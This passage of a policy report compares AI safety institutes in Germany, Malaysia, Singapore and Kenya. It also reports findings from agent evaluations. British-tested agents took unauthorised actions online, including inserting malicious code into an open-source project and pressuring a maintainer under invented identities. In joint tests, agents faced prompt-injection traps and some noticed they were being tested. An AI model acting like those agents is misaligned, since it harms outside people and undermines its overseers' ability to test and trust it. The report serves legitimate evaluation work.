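The government started with existing staff from the two bodies that form the institute's core: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which protects computer systems, and the Federal Network Agency, a regulator that now also leads enforcement of the EU AI Act in Germany. The interior and digital ministries jointly run the institute. The core was at work by early August, and on 31 August the ministries announced that the institute, now named AISI Deutschland, had opened in Berlin.

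The BSI deals with security, meaning attacks and misuse, and the network agency deals with safety, meaning unintended errors. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives the examples of a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour on an X-ray. It adds that the line between safety and security is not always clear, as when a model under test breaks into a real company's computers. The institute's first work seems narrower than these examples suggest. Invest in Berlin, which promotes the city to businesses, describes close study of leading models, especially their cyber capabilities and, increasingly, the danger of losing control of them.

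In a later phase, the ministries plan to enlarge the institute and widen its mandate. It will assess the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and pass security findings to business and civil society. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, consider the limits of this wider mandate the most important open question.

Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) argues for a narrow mandate. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants the institute to study cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and to leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the authorities that already handle them. It says a narrow mandate would help the institute resist political pressure and keep its technical reputation. Bitkom's members include most of the big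 technology companies, which have an interest in keeping a well-funded testing body away from consumer and employment questions.

Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and other institutions proposed a body that would also look at privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in jobs, health care, public services and policing. Kevin Baum, one of its designers, described it in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* as an umbrella organisation with links to science, industry, standards bodies and the authorities. These researchers have interests too, since such an organisation would give existing research centres a lasting role. Still, their list is closer to how most Germans will encounter AI, and Britain's institute is already testing the dangers on Bitkom's list.

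Pralle and colleagues worry more about uncertainty than about breadth, because developers may hold back unreleased models from a body that could later become a regulator. Developers already have reason to be suspicious, since both founding agencies have enforcement powers. The network agency, for example, could ask the European Commission to act against a company based on something the company had told the institute in confidence. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, without details about individual developers. That will be difficult while those agencies run the institute.

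### Who acts on a finding

The separation that developers want could leave no clear way to act on a serious finding, as Martin Wählisch, a commentator on technology policy, pointed out in September 2026. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) asked which authority could order a company to correct a fault, when the institute would have to involve the BSI, the network agency or the European AI Office, and when it should inform the public. He warned that without an agreed process for acting on test results, the institute could produce impressive research that changes nothing. He also noted that companies can cite government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found.

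His argument is in tension with that of Pralle and colleagues, but a mandate could accommodate both. It could keep ordinary results confidential and set in advance the level of danger at which the institute must notify a named authority. Developers would then know the terms before they handed over a model. Some would presumably still refuse, and Germany could do little on its own to change that, because under the EU AI Act the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

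Wählisch adds that the testers themselves can cause harm, which founders easily overlook. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it, though it detected the behaviour itself and published an account. Wählisch recommends strict limits on outside access, constant monitoring and independent review of serious incidents. A mandate that permits this kind of testing should include those duties and the money to carry them out.

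### Pay and legal form

German public bodies may struggle to compete with technology companies for the people Wildberger wants, because a rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* generally forbids federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues cite one payroll company's report that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45 per cent since 2023.

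They prefer a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. The model is SPRIND, the state-owned company that funds high-risk inventions for the federal government. SPRIND has its own law, passed in 2023, which lets it decide for itself to pay above the normal scale where there are compelling reasons. It can also manage 30 per cent of its yearly federal allocation itself and carry money over from one year to the next, which suits research whose priorities may change within weeks. The government would keep control as sole shareholder, with the power to appoint the director and give instructions, and a right to information.

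Bitkom also favours a GmbH, and so does KIRA, a German centre that studies AI risks, in *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the parliament's lobby register. But as Pralle and colleagues acknowledge, these freedoms come from SPRIND's special law rather than from the company form, so the institute would need a law of its own. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary public body could get the same exemptions. The British example suggests that it could, at least in a different legal system, because the British institute is part of a ministry and still pays more than the rest of the civil service. In Germany the company is mainly a way round a pay rule, so a country without such a rule has less reason to create a company.

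Proposed budgets range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to British levels. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million for the first two years, released in stages as the institute hires people of sufficient reputation, beginning with a technical leader who could attract the others. By October 2026 the federal government had not settled the institute's legal form or, as far as Pralle and colleagues report, its long-term budget.

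### Location

Several German states and cities wanted the institute. The Saarland offered temporary help with the rent and pointed to Saarbrücken's cluster of computer science institutes. Munich, Darmstadt, Dresden and Bonn also had supporters. The digital ministry, the interior ministry and the chancellery chose Berlin for the first phase, probably to keep the institute close to the government's work, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026). They have yet to decide where the larger institute will go.

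Pralle and colleagues think Berlin is the right choice for both phases. If the institute's main task is to advise ministers, sometimes at short notice and with classified material, it should be near them. They compare the institute with the foreign intelligence service, which moved its headquarters to Berlin from Pullach, near Munich, for similar reasons. The case for the Saarland rests on a German tradition of spreading federal bodies around the country and on the state's need for new industry. These are respectable aims, but they have little to do with testing AI. Saarbrücken would have had a much stronger claim if the government had mainly wanted a research laboratory.

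### Malaysia: an institute beside a company

In July 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a state company under the Ministry of Digital. The company took over from the National AI Office, created in December 2024, and coordinates AI policy and its implementation. At the same event the government announced a five-year action plan and the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, or MY-AISafe.

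Accounts of the launch differ on whether the company, AI Malaysia, or MY-AISafe is the national institute, because some also give the company the role of a national AI security institute. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* treats them as separate, with AI Malaysia steering the national agenda and MY-AISafe assessing and managing risks. This reading is more likely, since MY-AISafe has its own name and tasks. Its legal status is less certain. It could be an independent body, a department of the company or a network of experts from agencies, universities and firms. GovInsider reports no budget or staff number for it.

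MY-AISafe is meant to help regulators and other organisations evaluate and reduce the risks of adopting AI, and its announced work includes safety assessments and red-teaming. Its mandate is closer to that of the Australian institute than the British one. Malaysia was also drafting an AI governance bill, which it hoped to complete by the end of 2026. According to GovInsider, the bill's effect will depend on turning its principles into practical guidance for organisations in different sectors. Writing that guidance would be a useful first job for a new institute, and would not require access to a frontier model.

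Malaysia already has a state company of the kind some Germans want, but uses it to coordinate policy. If MY-AISafe ends up inside that company, the company will be responsible for both spreading AI and judging whether it is safe. Australia faces a milder version of this conflict, because its industry department houses both the institute and the National AI Centre, which encourages businesses to use AI. Germany has built some of the same conflict into its institute by asking it to assess opportunities as well as risks. A government with only one suitable ministry may be unable to avoid the overlap, but it could give the institute the right to publish findings that the ministry dislikes.

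### The choices side by side

Governments tend to decide last who must act on an institute's findings, although the answer affects the other questions about its mandate. If a health regulator must act on them, the institute needs to test AI systems already in use in health care, and access to unreleased models matters much less. The table shows how far each country had got at the latest date for which details are public.

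| Choice | Australia (November 2026) | Germany (October 2026) | Malaysia (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry or company | Part of the industry department | Run by two federal agencies under two ministries; state-owned company proposed | Announced beside a state company; legal status unclear |
| Advice or testing | Both, with testing of frontier systems under way | Both, starting with leading models | Both, with help for regulators and organisations that use AI |
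| Security only or wider harms | Wider harms, from model capabilities to everyday use | Security and safety; wider scope planned but undefined | Wider harms, mainly from the adoption of AI |
| Who must act on a finding | Existing regulators; a new AI safety regulator planned | No agreed route; the European Commission supervises general-purpose models | Existing regulators and the organisations themselves; AI bill in preparation |

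## Singapore: a small state that funds its own institute

Singapore gave the role of national AI safety institute to an existing university research centre, which had opened 18 months earlier. The centre cannot compel companies to do anything, and its public grant is about S$10 million a year, roughly one month's budget for the British institute. Yet it has led much of the joint testing by members of the international network. Singapore is too populous to count as a small state, so smaller countries may not be able to afford everything it does.

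### A research centre takes on a second job

In June 2022 Josephine Teo, the minister for communications and information, announced a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. It would lead national research on "trust technologies", such as ways of analysing personal data without exposing it, and checking AI systems was only one part of its agenda. The S$50 million in funding came from two public bodies, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital economy. Under the plan in IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), the centre would fund research, help companies turn ideas into products and train 100 researchers and engineers.

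IMDA made the centre the national AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit ended, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA kept overall responsibility. It sets policy and represents the institute abroad, and the two bodies share the technical work, with the centre in the lead, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. This gives test results a direct route to a regulator, which Germany has yet to arrange. But IMDA's powers cover telecommunications, media and personal data, so another body would probably handle a fault in a hospital's AI system. IMDA also has the conflict of interest that Malaysia may face, because it promotes the industry whose products the institute tests.

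The grant began on 1 October 2022. Lam Kwok Yan, the centre's executive director, gives its term as five years in the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*, so it will run out in September 2027 unless the funders renew it. The grant predates the institute and also pays for privacy research and grants to companies. The A$11 million a year that the ADM+S Centre attributed to Singapore's institute is probably this whole grant, and if so, it overstates what the university centre spends on AI safety. The figure also leaves out the salaries of IMDA officials who work on AI testing, which presumably come from the authority's own budget.

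Neither body gives a separate budget or staff number for the institute, but a paper on the network's third joint test offers a clue to its staffing. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 contributors without their employers. The order of the names suggests that 12 came from Singapore, nine of whom had also worked on the previous exercise. The core testing team may therefore be about a dozen people, some of them perhaps from IMDA.

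### Looking for a gap

IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas for the institute: methods of testing AI models, safe design and deployment, the risks of AI-generated content, and governance. IMDA wanted the institute to address gaps in the global science of AI safety and to build on Singapore's earlier work. That work included AI Verify, a toolkit launched in 2022 that companies can use to test their AI systems and show the results to others.

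These four areas are too broad to prevent duplication, since Britain was already working on testing and safe development. The institute specialised later, through its choice of topics. Its tests now focus mainly on how AI systems behave across languages and cultures, and on how agents behave when they carry out tasks. It also studies emotional dependence on AI and people's habit of letting it think for them.

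The language work suits Singapore, which has four official languages (English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil), and larger institutes had left a gap there. The early British tests concentrated on dangerous capabilities, which matter whatever language a user speaks, rather than on whether a model's safeguards hold in Malay. The gap is less obvious for agents, which Britain and the United States also test, but Singapore has concentrated on routine office work, where an agent can do damage without anyone attacking it. With South Korea's institute, it tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, agents sometimes completed the work correctly but mishandled sensitive data, which a check of only the finished work would have missed.

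In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute argued in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* that evaluators should pay more attention to the products built around models. A model that makes up historical facts may make up a refund policy when a company uses it as a customer service chatbot, and an agent may pay the wrong refund. The institute recommends testing the product with the same filters and connected tools its users would have, but isolated from live systems. Evaluators should decide which failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur. Where they cannot set an absolute standard, they can compare the product with its previous version or with a person doing the same job.

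A state without connections in Silicon Valley could do this kind of testing, because it requires cooperation from the bank or hospital that runs the system, not from the model's developer. But the results are less useful to other countries. The institute concedes that they depend so much on their setting that it is hard to compare results across products.

### Ten languages

The network ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, its second in February 2025 and its third in July 2025. Nine of the ten members, all except the United States, took part in the second and third.

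Singapore led the second exercise, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also names Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders. The members wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether an AI grader can replace a human one.

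The institutes chose two models with openly available weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English test set had 699 prompts from three public collections, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, often by machine first, and native speakers checked the translations. Some languages got only part of the set.

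Singapore then ran the tests on Moonshot, its open-source testing toolkit, and sent the answers out with a grading guide. Staff at each institute graded answers in one to three languages, marking whether each was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether the model had refused. A third model graded the same answers for comparison.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, English trailed the best other language by about 8 per cent for one model and 14 per cent for the other.

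The AI grader disagreed with the human graders in more than 5 per cent of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese. A warning at the start of a harmful answer often misled it. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained the practical requirements and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

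Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong emigrants in Canada. A prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was therefore useless as a test, because the copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Most languages also had few graders, and the published results come from a single run in each language.

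### From answers to actions

In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cyberattacks. For Singapore's strand, the institutes took most of the tasks from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger, or a set of tweets to post, one of which included a password.

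The third exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The institutes chose languages that their own staff could read and translate. Neither exercise included Tamil, and the third tested only two of Singapore's four official languages, although Singapore helped lead it.

| | Second exercise | Third exercise, fraud and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| What the models did | Answered prompts | Carried out tasks with simulated tools |
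| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | A larger closed model and a smaller open one, both unnamed |
| Material per language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average share of safe results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between AI and human graders | Over 5% in six languages, at most 18.9% | 15–36% for one grader, 23–41% for the other |

Seah and colleagues read the lower scores as a sign that safety is harder to achieve with agents than with chatbots, but caution that the models and tasks were different. The scoring also makes agents look more dangerous than they were. On the innocent tasks, an agent failed if it leaked a password, refused to help or could not work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of innocent tasks ended in an execution failure. Because the pass rate does not separate harmful agents from incompetent ones, a more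 capable agent might score better without being any more careful.

Software was harder to translate than sentences. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, and the tool failed. A simulation of the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept search commands that work on the real one. A few agents noticed that the tools were fake. One agent that had to invent an identity and apply for a social security number did so, then observed that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically". The tests overstate the danger if agents behave worse when they know that nothing is real, but could also understate it if other agents behave better under observation.

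The human graders disagreed too. Some thought an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor, while others expected it to remove the patient's name first. The AI graders made cruder mistakes, such as treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were usually more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, where both AI graders were stricter. The disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a country whose main language has few speakers online would have the most reason to distrust an automatic test.

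Another weakness in Singapore's results is that its strand ran each task only once for each model and language. In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office had two open models attempt each hacking puzzle ten times. On the easier of two sets, one model solved 57 per cent of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the second model did so for 49 per cent. Fraud tasks may be more predictable than hacking puzzles, but small differences between languages in a single run mean little. Seah and colleagues point out that a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

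Some results from the cyber strand should help poorer teams, because a team could have stopped testing much earlier and reached nearly the same conclusion. Ten attempts at a puzzle gave little more certainty than five, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process brought almost no extra successes.

Both reports came out as papers in January 2026, but they describe 2025 tests of models that companies have since replaced, so their scores are poor evidence about current systems. Their descriptions of mistakes remain more useful, because those mistakes are likely to recur in any multilingual test.

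### What Singapore gets in return

The exercises gave Singapore a more prominent position than its budget or AI industry would have. It ran the main language tests, wrote the grading guides and led the analysis, while larger countries supplied translators and graders. The network adopted Singapore's toolkit for this work. The institute has since run smaller tests with Japan, Canada and South Korea. The EU AI Office signed a cooperation arrangement with Singapore in November 2024. IMDA has also hosted two international meetings on priorities for AI safety research. The second brought together more than 100 scientists from 13 countries, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

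This standing has not brought Singapore early access to models. On 14 October 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry that promises technical exchanges on evaluating Anthropic's models. At the signing, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann argued for working with safety institutes because, when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". The same day Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Organisations in Singapore can apply to the company's cyber verification programme on the same terms as anyone else.

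Anthropic has commercial reasons to please Singapore. GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion investment round in the company in February 2026, and Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in use of Anthropic's Claude models relative to population. Yet Anthropic gave access to Mythos to Britain rather than Singapore. Britain's large team had tested frontier models for more than two years and worked closely with the country's intelligence agencies, which probably mattered more to the company than investment or customers.

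The lack of early access does less harm to Singapore's programme than it would to Britain's, because most of Singapore's work concerns products already in use. It still matters, because safeguards that fail in Malay are easier to repair before release than after millions of people have begun using the model. A Singaporean bank could learn from the reports on the joint exercises how to test a chatbot, but not which one to buy, because Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested without saying which got which scores, and Seah and colleagues do not name theirs.

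### What other states could copy

Singapore paid for the centre from a national research plan. Another small state would find that funding hard to match, though money is not the hardest part. A narrower body without the industry grants and training targets would cost less. A foreign donor could also provide a few million dollars a year, but Singapore's institute can choose its topics without a donor's approval.

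The university and the regulator took longer to build. Nanyang already had researchers in computing and privacy when IMDA was looking for a host, and the centre had 18 months to recruit before it had to act as a national institute. IMDA had experience regulating telecommunications and media companies, and ten companies from different sectors had helped it try out AI Verify. A government that designated a university centre without such a regulator would get research, but might have nobody to turn the results into rules. Singapore also had a large market for AI services and could persuade scientists and companies to attend its meetings. A country of one million people would struggle to match either advantage.

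Singapore's designation of an institute is easy to copy. It required no new agency, and the network's founding statement allowed for government-mandated offices as well as institutes. The testing tools, Moonshot and the prompts from the second exercise, are free and public. A government that cannot afford a laboratory could follow the institute's advice to start with a small sample of cases from one system already in use, such as a chatbot at a public hospital.

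The most valuable thing a very small state could bring to a joint test is probably its language. Neither Singapore nor Britain can do the grading and translation for siSwati or Haitian Creole. In the third exercise, graders for each language assessed two models on 156 tasks, or 312 records of an agent's work. A few trained people could do that in weeks, although someone who can program and knows the language would have to translate the 132 simulated tools.

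## Kenya: a seat in the international network before an institute

Kenya joined the international network at its first meeting in November 2024 and is still the only African member. It had no institute then, and in early December 2026 there was no public evidence that it had one. The government has included an institute in its AI strategy and a draft policy, but it has announced no founding decision, budget, host or staff. Kenya has more than 50 million people, so it is not a small state. But smaller countries may also be able to join the network before they can test anything, and Kenya's two years as a member suggest what they would gain.

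### How Kenya got its seat

President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024. No other African country had such a post, according to the journal Intermedia. In December 2025 Kenya led the UN Environment Assembly in adopting a resolution on AI and the environment, according to *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026).

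Italy and Germany had been potential members of the network, but in September 2024 US cabinet members Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken confirmed that Kenya would take the last seat instead. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff and that typical budgets were around $10 million a year, while Kenya and Australia had not clearly said whether they would set up an institute.

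Thigo's office presumably counted as one of the "government mandated offices" that the network accepts alongside institutes. CSIS argued that developing countries could point out risks that the other members and their companies had missed. But it warned that members without technical expertise would make cooperation more expensive, and suggested that future applicants should first show a minimum of expertise. Kenya would probably have failed such a test in 2024. Its admission looks like a diplomatic choice to widen representation.

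According to Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, Thigo represented Kenya in San Francisco, where the members spent two days on AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* quotes his hope that the network would share knowledge and "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". The members also agreed that risk assessments should be reproducible, so that others can repeat them and compare the results, but Kenya had no national team that could do this.

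### British support

Before Kenya joined the network, Britain had encouraged it to set up an institute. In the first week of June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit, a Kenyan delegation spent four days in Britain. The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), a think tank in Nairobi, organised the visit with the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The delegates included John Kiarie, who chaired the parliamentary committee on communication and innovation, and Senator Crystal Asige. They met officials, researchers, start-ups and civil society groups.

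The visit was part of a British programme on emerging technologies that Kenya was the first to try. According to ACTS's *Kenya-UK partnership on emerging technologies*, the organisers hoped it would help Kenya plan an "Emerging Tech Institute and Action Lab", possibly twinned with the British safety institute. The visit ended with four recommendations, which appear in ACTS's *UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund*:

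- lasting partnerships between organisations in the two countries
- a Kenyan AI safety institute modelled on the British one
- a comprehensive framework for governing AI
- a fund for projects through which Kenyans and Britons could learn from each other.

The organisers also expected the two countries to agree on a definition of AI safety that suited Kenya and its region and took account of equity and inclusion. This did not fit well with the second recommendation. The British institute mostly tested new models for dangerous capabilities, and eight months later ministers told it not to work on bias. A close copy of it would have neglected some of the concerns that the Kenyan side had been promised a say in defining. It would also have needed early access to models, which developers had little reason to give Kenya.

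The fund was the first of the four recommendations to produce anything. ACTS and the Turing Institute launched it in September 2024 with British aid money, to support applied AI research, ethics and standards, and safety frameworks. ACTS lists three rounds of recipients. The first included the United States International University-Africa in Nairobi, Dedan Kimathi University of Technology, Britain's Institute of Development Studies, an organisation called THink, and the Kenyan and British statistics offices. The second went to the Kenyan judiciary, with the ICT ministry and a regional centre of excellence, and to Dedan Kimathi, with Northumbria University. The third went only to the United States International University-Africa.

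ACTS does not publish the size of the fund, the value of any grant, or the projects' titles or results, and no other public source seems to provide them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the money went to safety and how much to applied research. Grants spread across universities and public offices can build useful contacts, but they don't create a permanent testing team. The second round may still be useful to a future institute, because a faulty AI system could do serious harm in courts and ministries.

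British support continued after the fund began. Kenya's AI strategy acknowledges help from the Foreign Office and from German, EU and Canadian bodies. In November 2025 UK International Development helped host the workshop that began work on a national AI policy, according to TechAfrica News (2025). Britain has therefore had some part in each of the plans for a Kenyan institute, from the 2024 recommendation to the latest draft policy, but it has announced no money for the institute itself.

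### The institute on paper

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute" as a project, alongside two related projects to write local safety standards and enforce them through audits. The entry names no host or budget. The only measure of success for this group of projects is the number of safety and ethics policies and regulations that Kenya adopts, so the government could report progress without founding an institute or testing any AI systems.

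The committee drafting the national policy hoped to finish by June 2026, according to the news site iAfrica. The ministry published the draft in July and asked for comments between 21 July and 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*. The draft names the proposed body the Kenya AI Safety Institute (KAISI) and describes its tasks in more detail. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* describes an independent technical centre that would test and red-team models, compare their performance and track incidents. Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*, reports that KAISI would check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are widely deployed.

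The two accounts are compatible, but the second suggests a larger job. If a bank or hospital had to wait for the institute's assessment before using a system, the institute would need legal authority and enough staff to avoid delays. The draft would also require independent audits of high-risk systems. The institute could do these audits itself or, with far fewer staff, set the method and leave the audits to private firms. Either way, the planned remit covers deployment risks such as unfair loan decisions, so it is closer to the Australian and Malaysian mandates than to the British one.

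The policy would not by itself give the institute legal powers. It is meant to guide a later AI Governance Act. In September 2026 Emmanuel Kata, secretary of the government's ICT Security Directorate, said officials were still validating the draft policy and that public participation would begin once the ministry's leaders had approved it (The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). This is hard to reconcile with the July consultation, unless the ministry plans another round.

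A separate bill has also stalled. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 would create an AI commissioner, nominated by the president and approved by Parliament, who would sort AI systems into four classes of risk. The bill's supporting memorandum stresses the need for a dedicated oversight body (EY, 2026). As a regulator, the commissioner would need a source of technical evidence. On 7 October the Senate's ICT committee advised senators not to proceed with the bill until the national policy was ready. iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* reports that the bill was due for its second reading on 26 November, but that the Senate had published no outcome by 1 December.

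Kenya has no dedicated AI law in force, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The High Court has given the government and Parliament until 13 May 2027, three months before the August general election, to complete a legal and policy framework. The deadline may speed up the policy, but the government could presumably satisfy the court with a policy and a law without funding the institute.

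The cabinet set up a standing committee on AI on 30 June 2026 to steer the strategy and coordinate ministries. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, published by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, suggests that the committee could settle questions of mandate and resources between departments. So the committee is the most likely body to decide who will host the institute and who will pay for it. The draft policy would add a steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat and technical working groups. Kenya could have several bodies coordinating AI policy before it has an institute to test AI systems.

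Meanwhile, other officials are doing work that might fall to an institute. A multi-agency committee led by the State Department for ICT has proposed a national framework against AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfakes. It recommends risk assessments for critical systems and better coordination during incidents, according to iAfrica's *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*. The ministry gave no timeline. The proposals came while the government was investigating hackers' claims that they had stolen about 740GB of data from eCitizen, the portal for most public services.

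### The ACTS AI Institute

A different body, the ACTS AI Institute, has already opened. ACTS launched it online, apparently in 2025, and Mboyah, in *Kenya’s Inaugural AI Institute to Advance Innovation, Research*, called it the first of its kind in Kenya. Its head, Winston Ojenge, took part in the 2024 visit to Britain. The institute works across Africa on AI policy, training, employment and applications in farming and health care. It also plans to set up expert groups on AI risks and hold a yearly AI safety conference, according to Briton, in *Africa*.

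The institute belongs to a think tank, and neither account of its launch mentions a mandate from the Kenyan state. ACTS's *Africa Marks a Historic Step towards Ethical AI Development* traces the institute's origins to AI4D, a donor programme funded mainly by Britain and Canada, with Swedish support.

The government could still designate the ACTS institute as the national institute, as Singapore did with a university centre. ACTS already has researchers and contacts in both governments. But its institute also develops AI tools for farmers and clinics, so it might have to assess its own products or those of its partners. Singapore's centre had public money and did not depend on foreign donors. If Kenya designated the ACTS institute without public funding for the work, donors could strongly influence what it tested.

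### What the seat brings

The clearest benefit so far has come from the network's joint tests. The second and third tests covered Kiswahili, the only language native to Africa in either. It probably would not have been included without Kenya, since no other member uses it as a main language. Millions of people in neighbouring countries also speak it, so the weaknesses the tests found in Kiswahili matter beyond Kenya.

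Kenya's contribution of fraud tasks to the third exercise also suggests that some people working with the government already have relevant skills.

Members may receive other information in private, though outsiders can't judge how much. Some of the best material is public, including the International AI Safety Report 2026. Its lead writer, Carina Prunkl, presented the findings in Nairobi in September.

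The seat also gives Kenya a voice and more invitations. In September 2026 Thigo said that Kenya was preparing a declaration on AI safety with other countries, including Australia and Britain (Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*). Kenya was particularly concerned about risks to children. The declaration may have been the joint statement that Ruto and 21 other leaders issued that month. Kenya was also active at the UN, so it might have received some of these invitations without joining the network.

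It is less clear that Kenya has influenced what the network tests. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that international efforts measure model risks and overlook deployment risks. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, gives the examples of credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers and a medical translation tool that fails in an untested language.

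Her criticism applies to Britain's institute more than to Singapore's, and the joint tests on languages and fraud partly answer it. But those tests used sample prompts and simulated tools, and none examined a lending system or a health service in use in Kenya. An official who asks for such a test would have a stronger case with a team that could help run it. A CSIS paper, written with Microsoft's support, proposed that members who contribute more money, staff and expertise should have more say in the network, which would leave Kenya with very little influence. CSIS openly wanted the United States to lead the network, so its proposal was not neutral.

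### What the seat cannot bring

Membership cannot give Kenyan regulators independent tests of the systems they oversee. The Central Bank's draft guidelines, for example, ask banks that use advanced AI to consider bias and whether they can explain its decisions. If a bank replied that its lending model was fair, the Central Bank would have to check the claim itself, pay a private firm to check it, or accept the bank's word. Another member's test of the underlying model would not show whether the bank's lending model was fair.

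The network also does not oblige any company to show Kenya an unreleased model. In September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on cooperation in responsible AI and research (Whitehead 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). This could help train Kenyan researchers, but Anthropic cannot independently assess its own models. Even Singapore, which has a much stronger testing programme, gets no priority access to Anthropic's new models.

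Kenya can begin without that access. Companies have long employed Kenyans to label data and moderate online content, so many Kenyans probably have experience judging harmful material, which the human graders in the joint tests needed. The draft policy also includes a programme to collect data in Kiswahili and other Kenyan languages, some of which could become test material. A small team could draw on this experience and data to examine a public chatbot or a lender's system with the operator's permission.

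That would still require a host and a salary budget. Australia, which was as undecided as Kenya in 2024, announced and funded its institute a year later. Kenya has since described its institute in more detail, but has not said who will run it or how much it will spend.

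## The African Hub in Cape Town and other donor-funded centres

The donor programme that funds the ACTS AI Institute in Nairobi also funds the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened at the University of Cape Town (UCT) in September 2025. The Hub's remit covers the whole continent, but no African government founded it, and its grant comes from Britain and Canada.

### AI4D and its £58 million

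Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) began in 2020 as a partnership between Sweden's aid agency and the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian state body that funds research in poorer countries. The two put up CAD20 million over five years, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. The money supported three policy research hubs, three university laboratories and nearly 100 locally led inventions.

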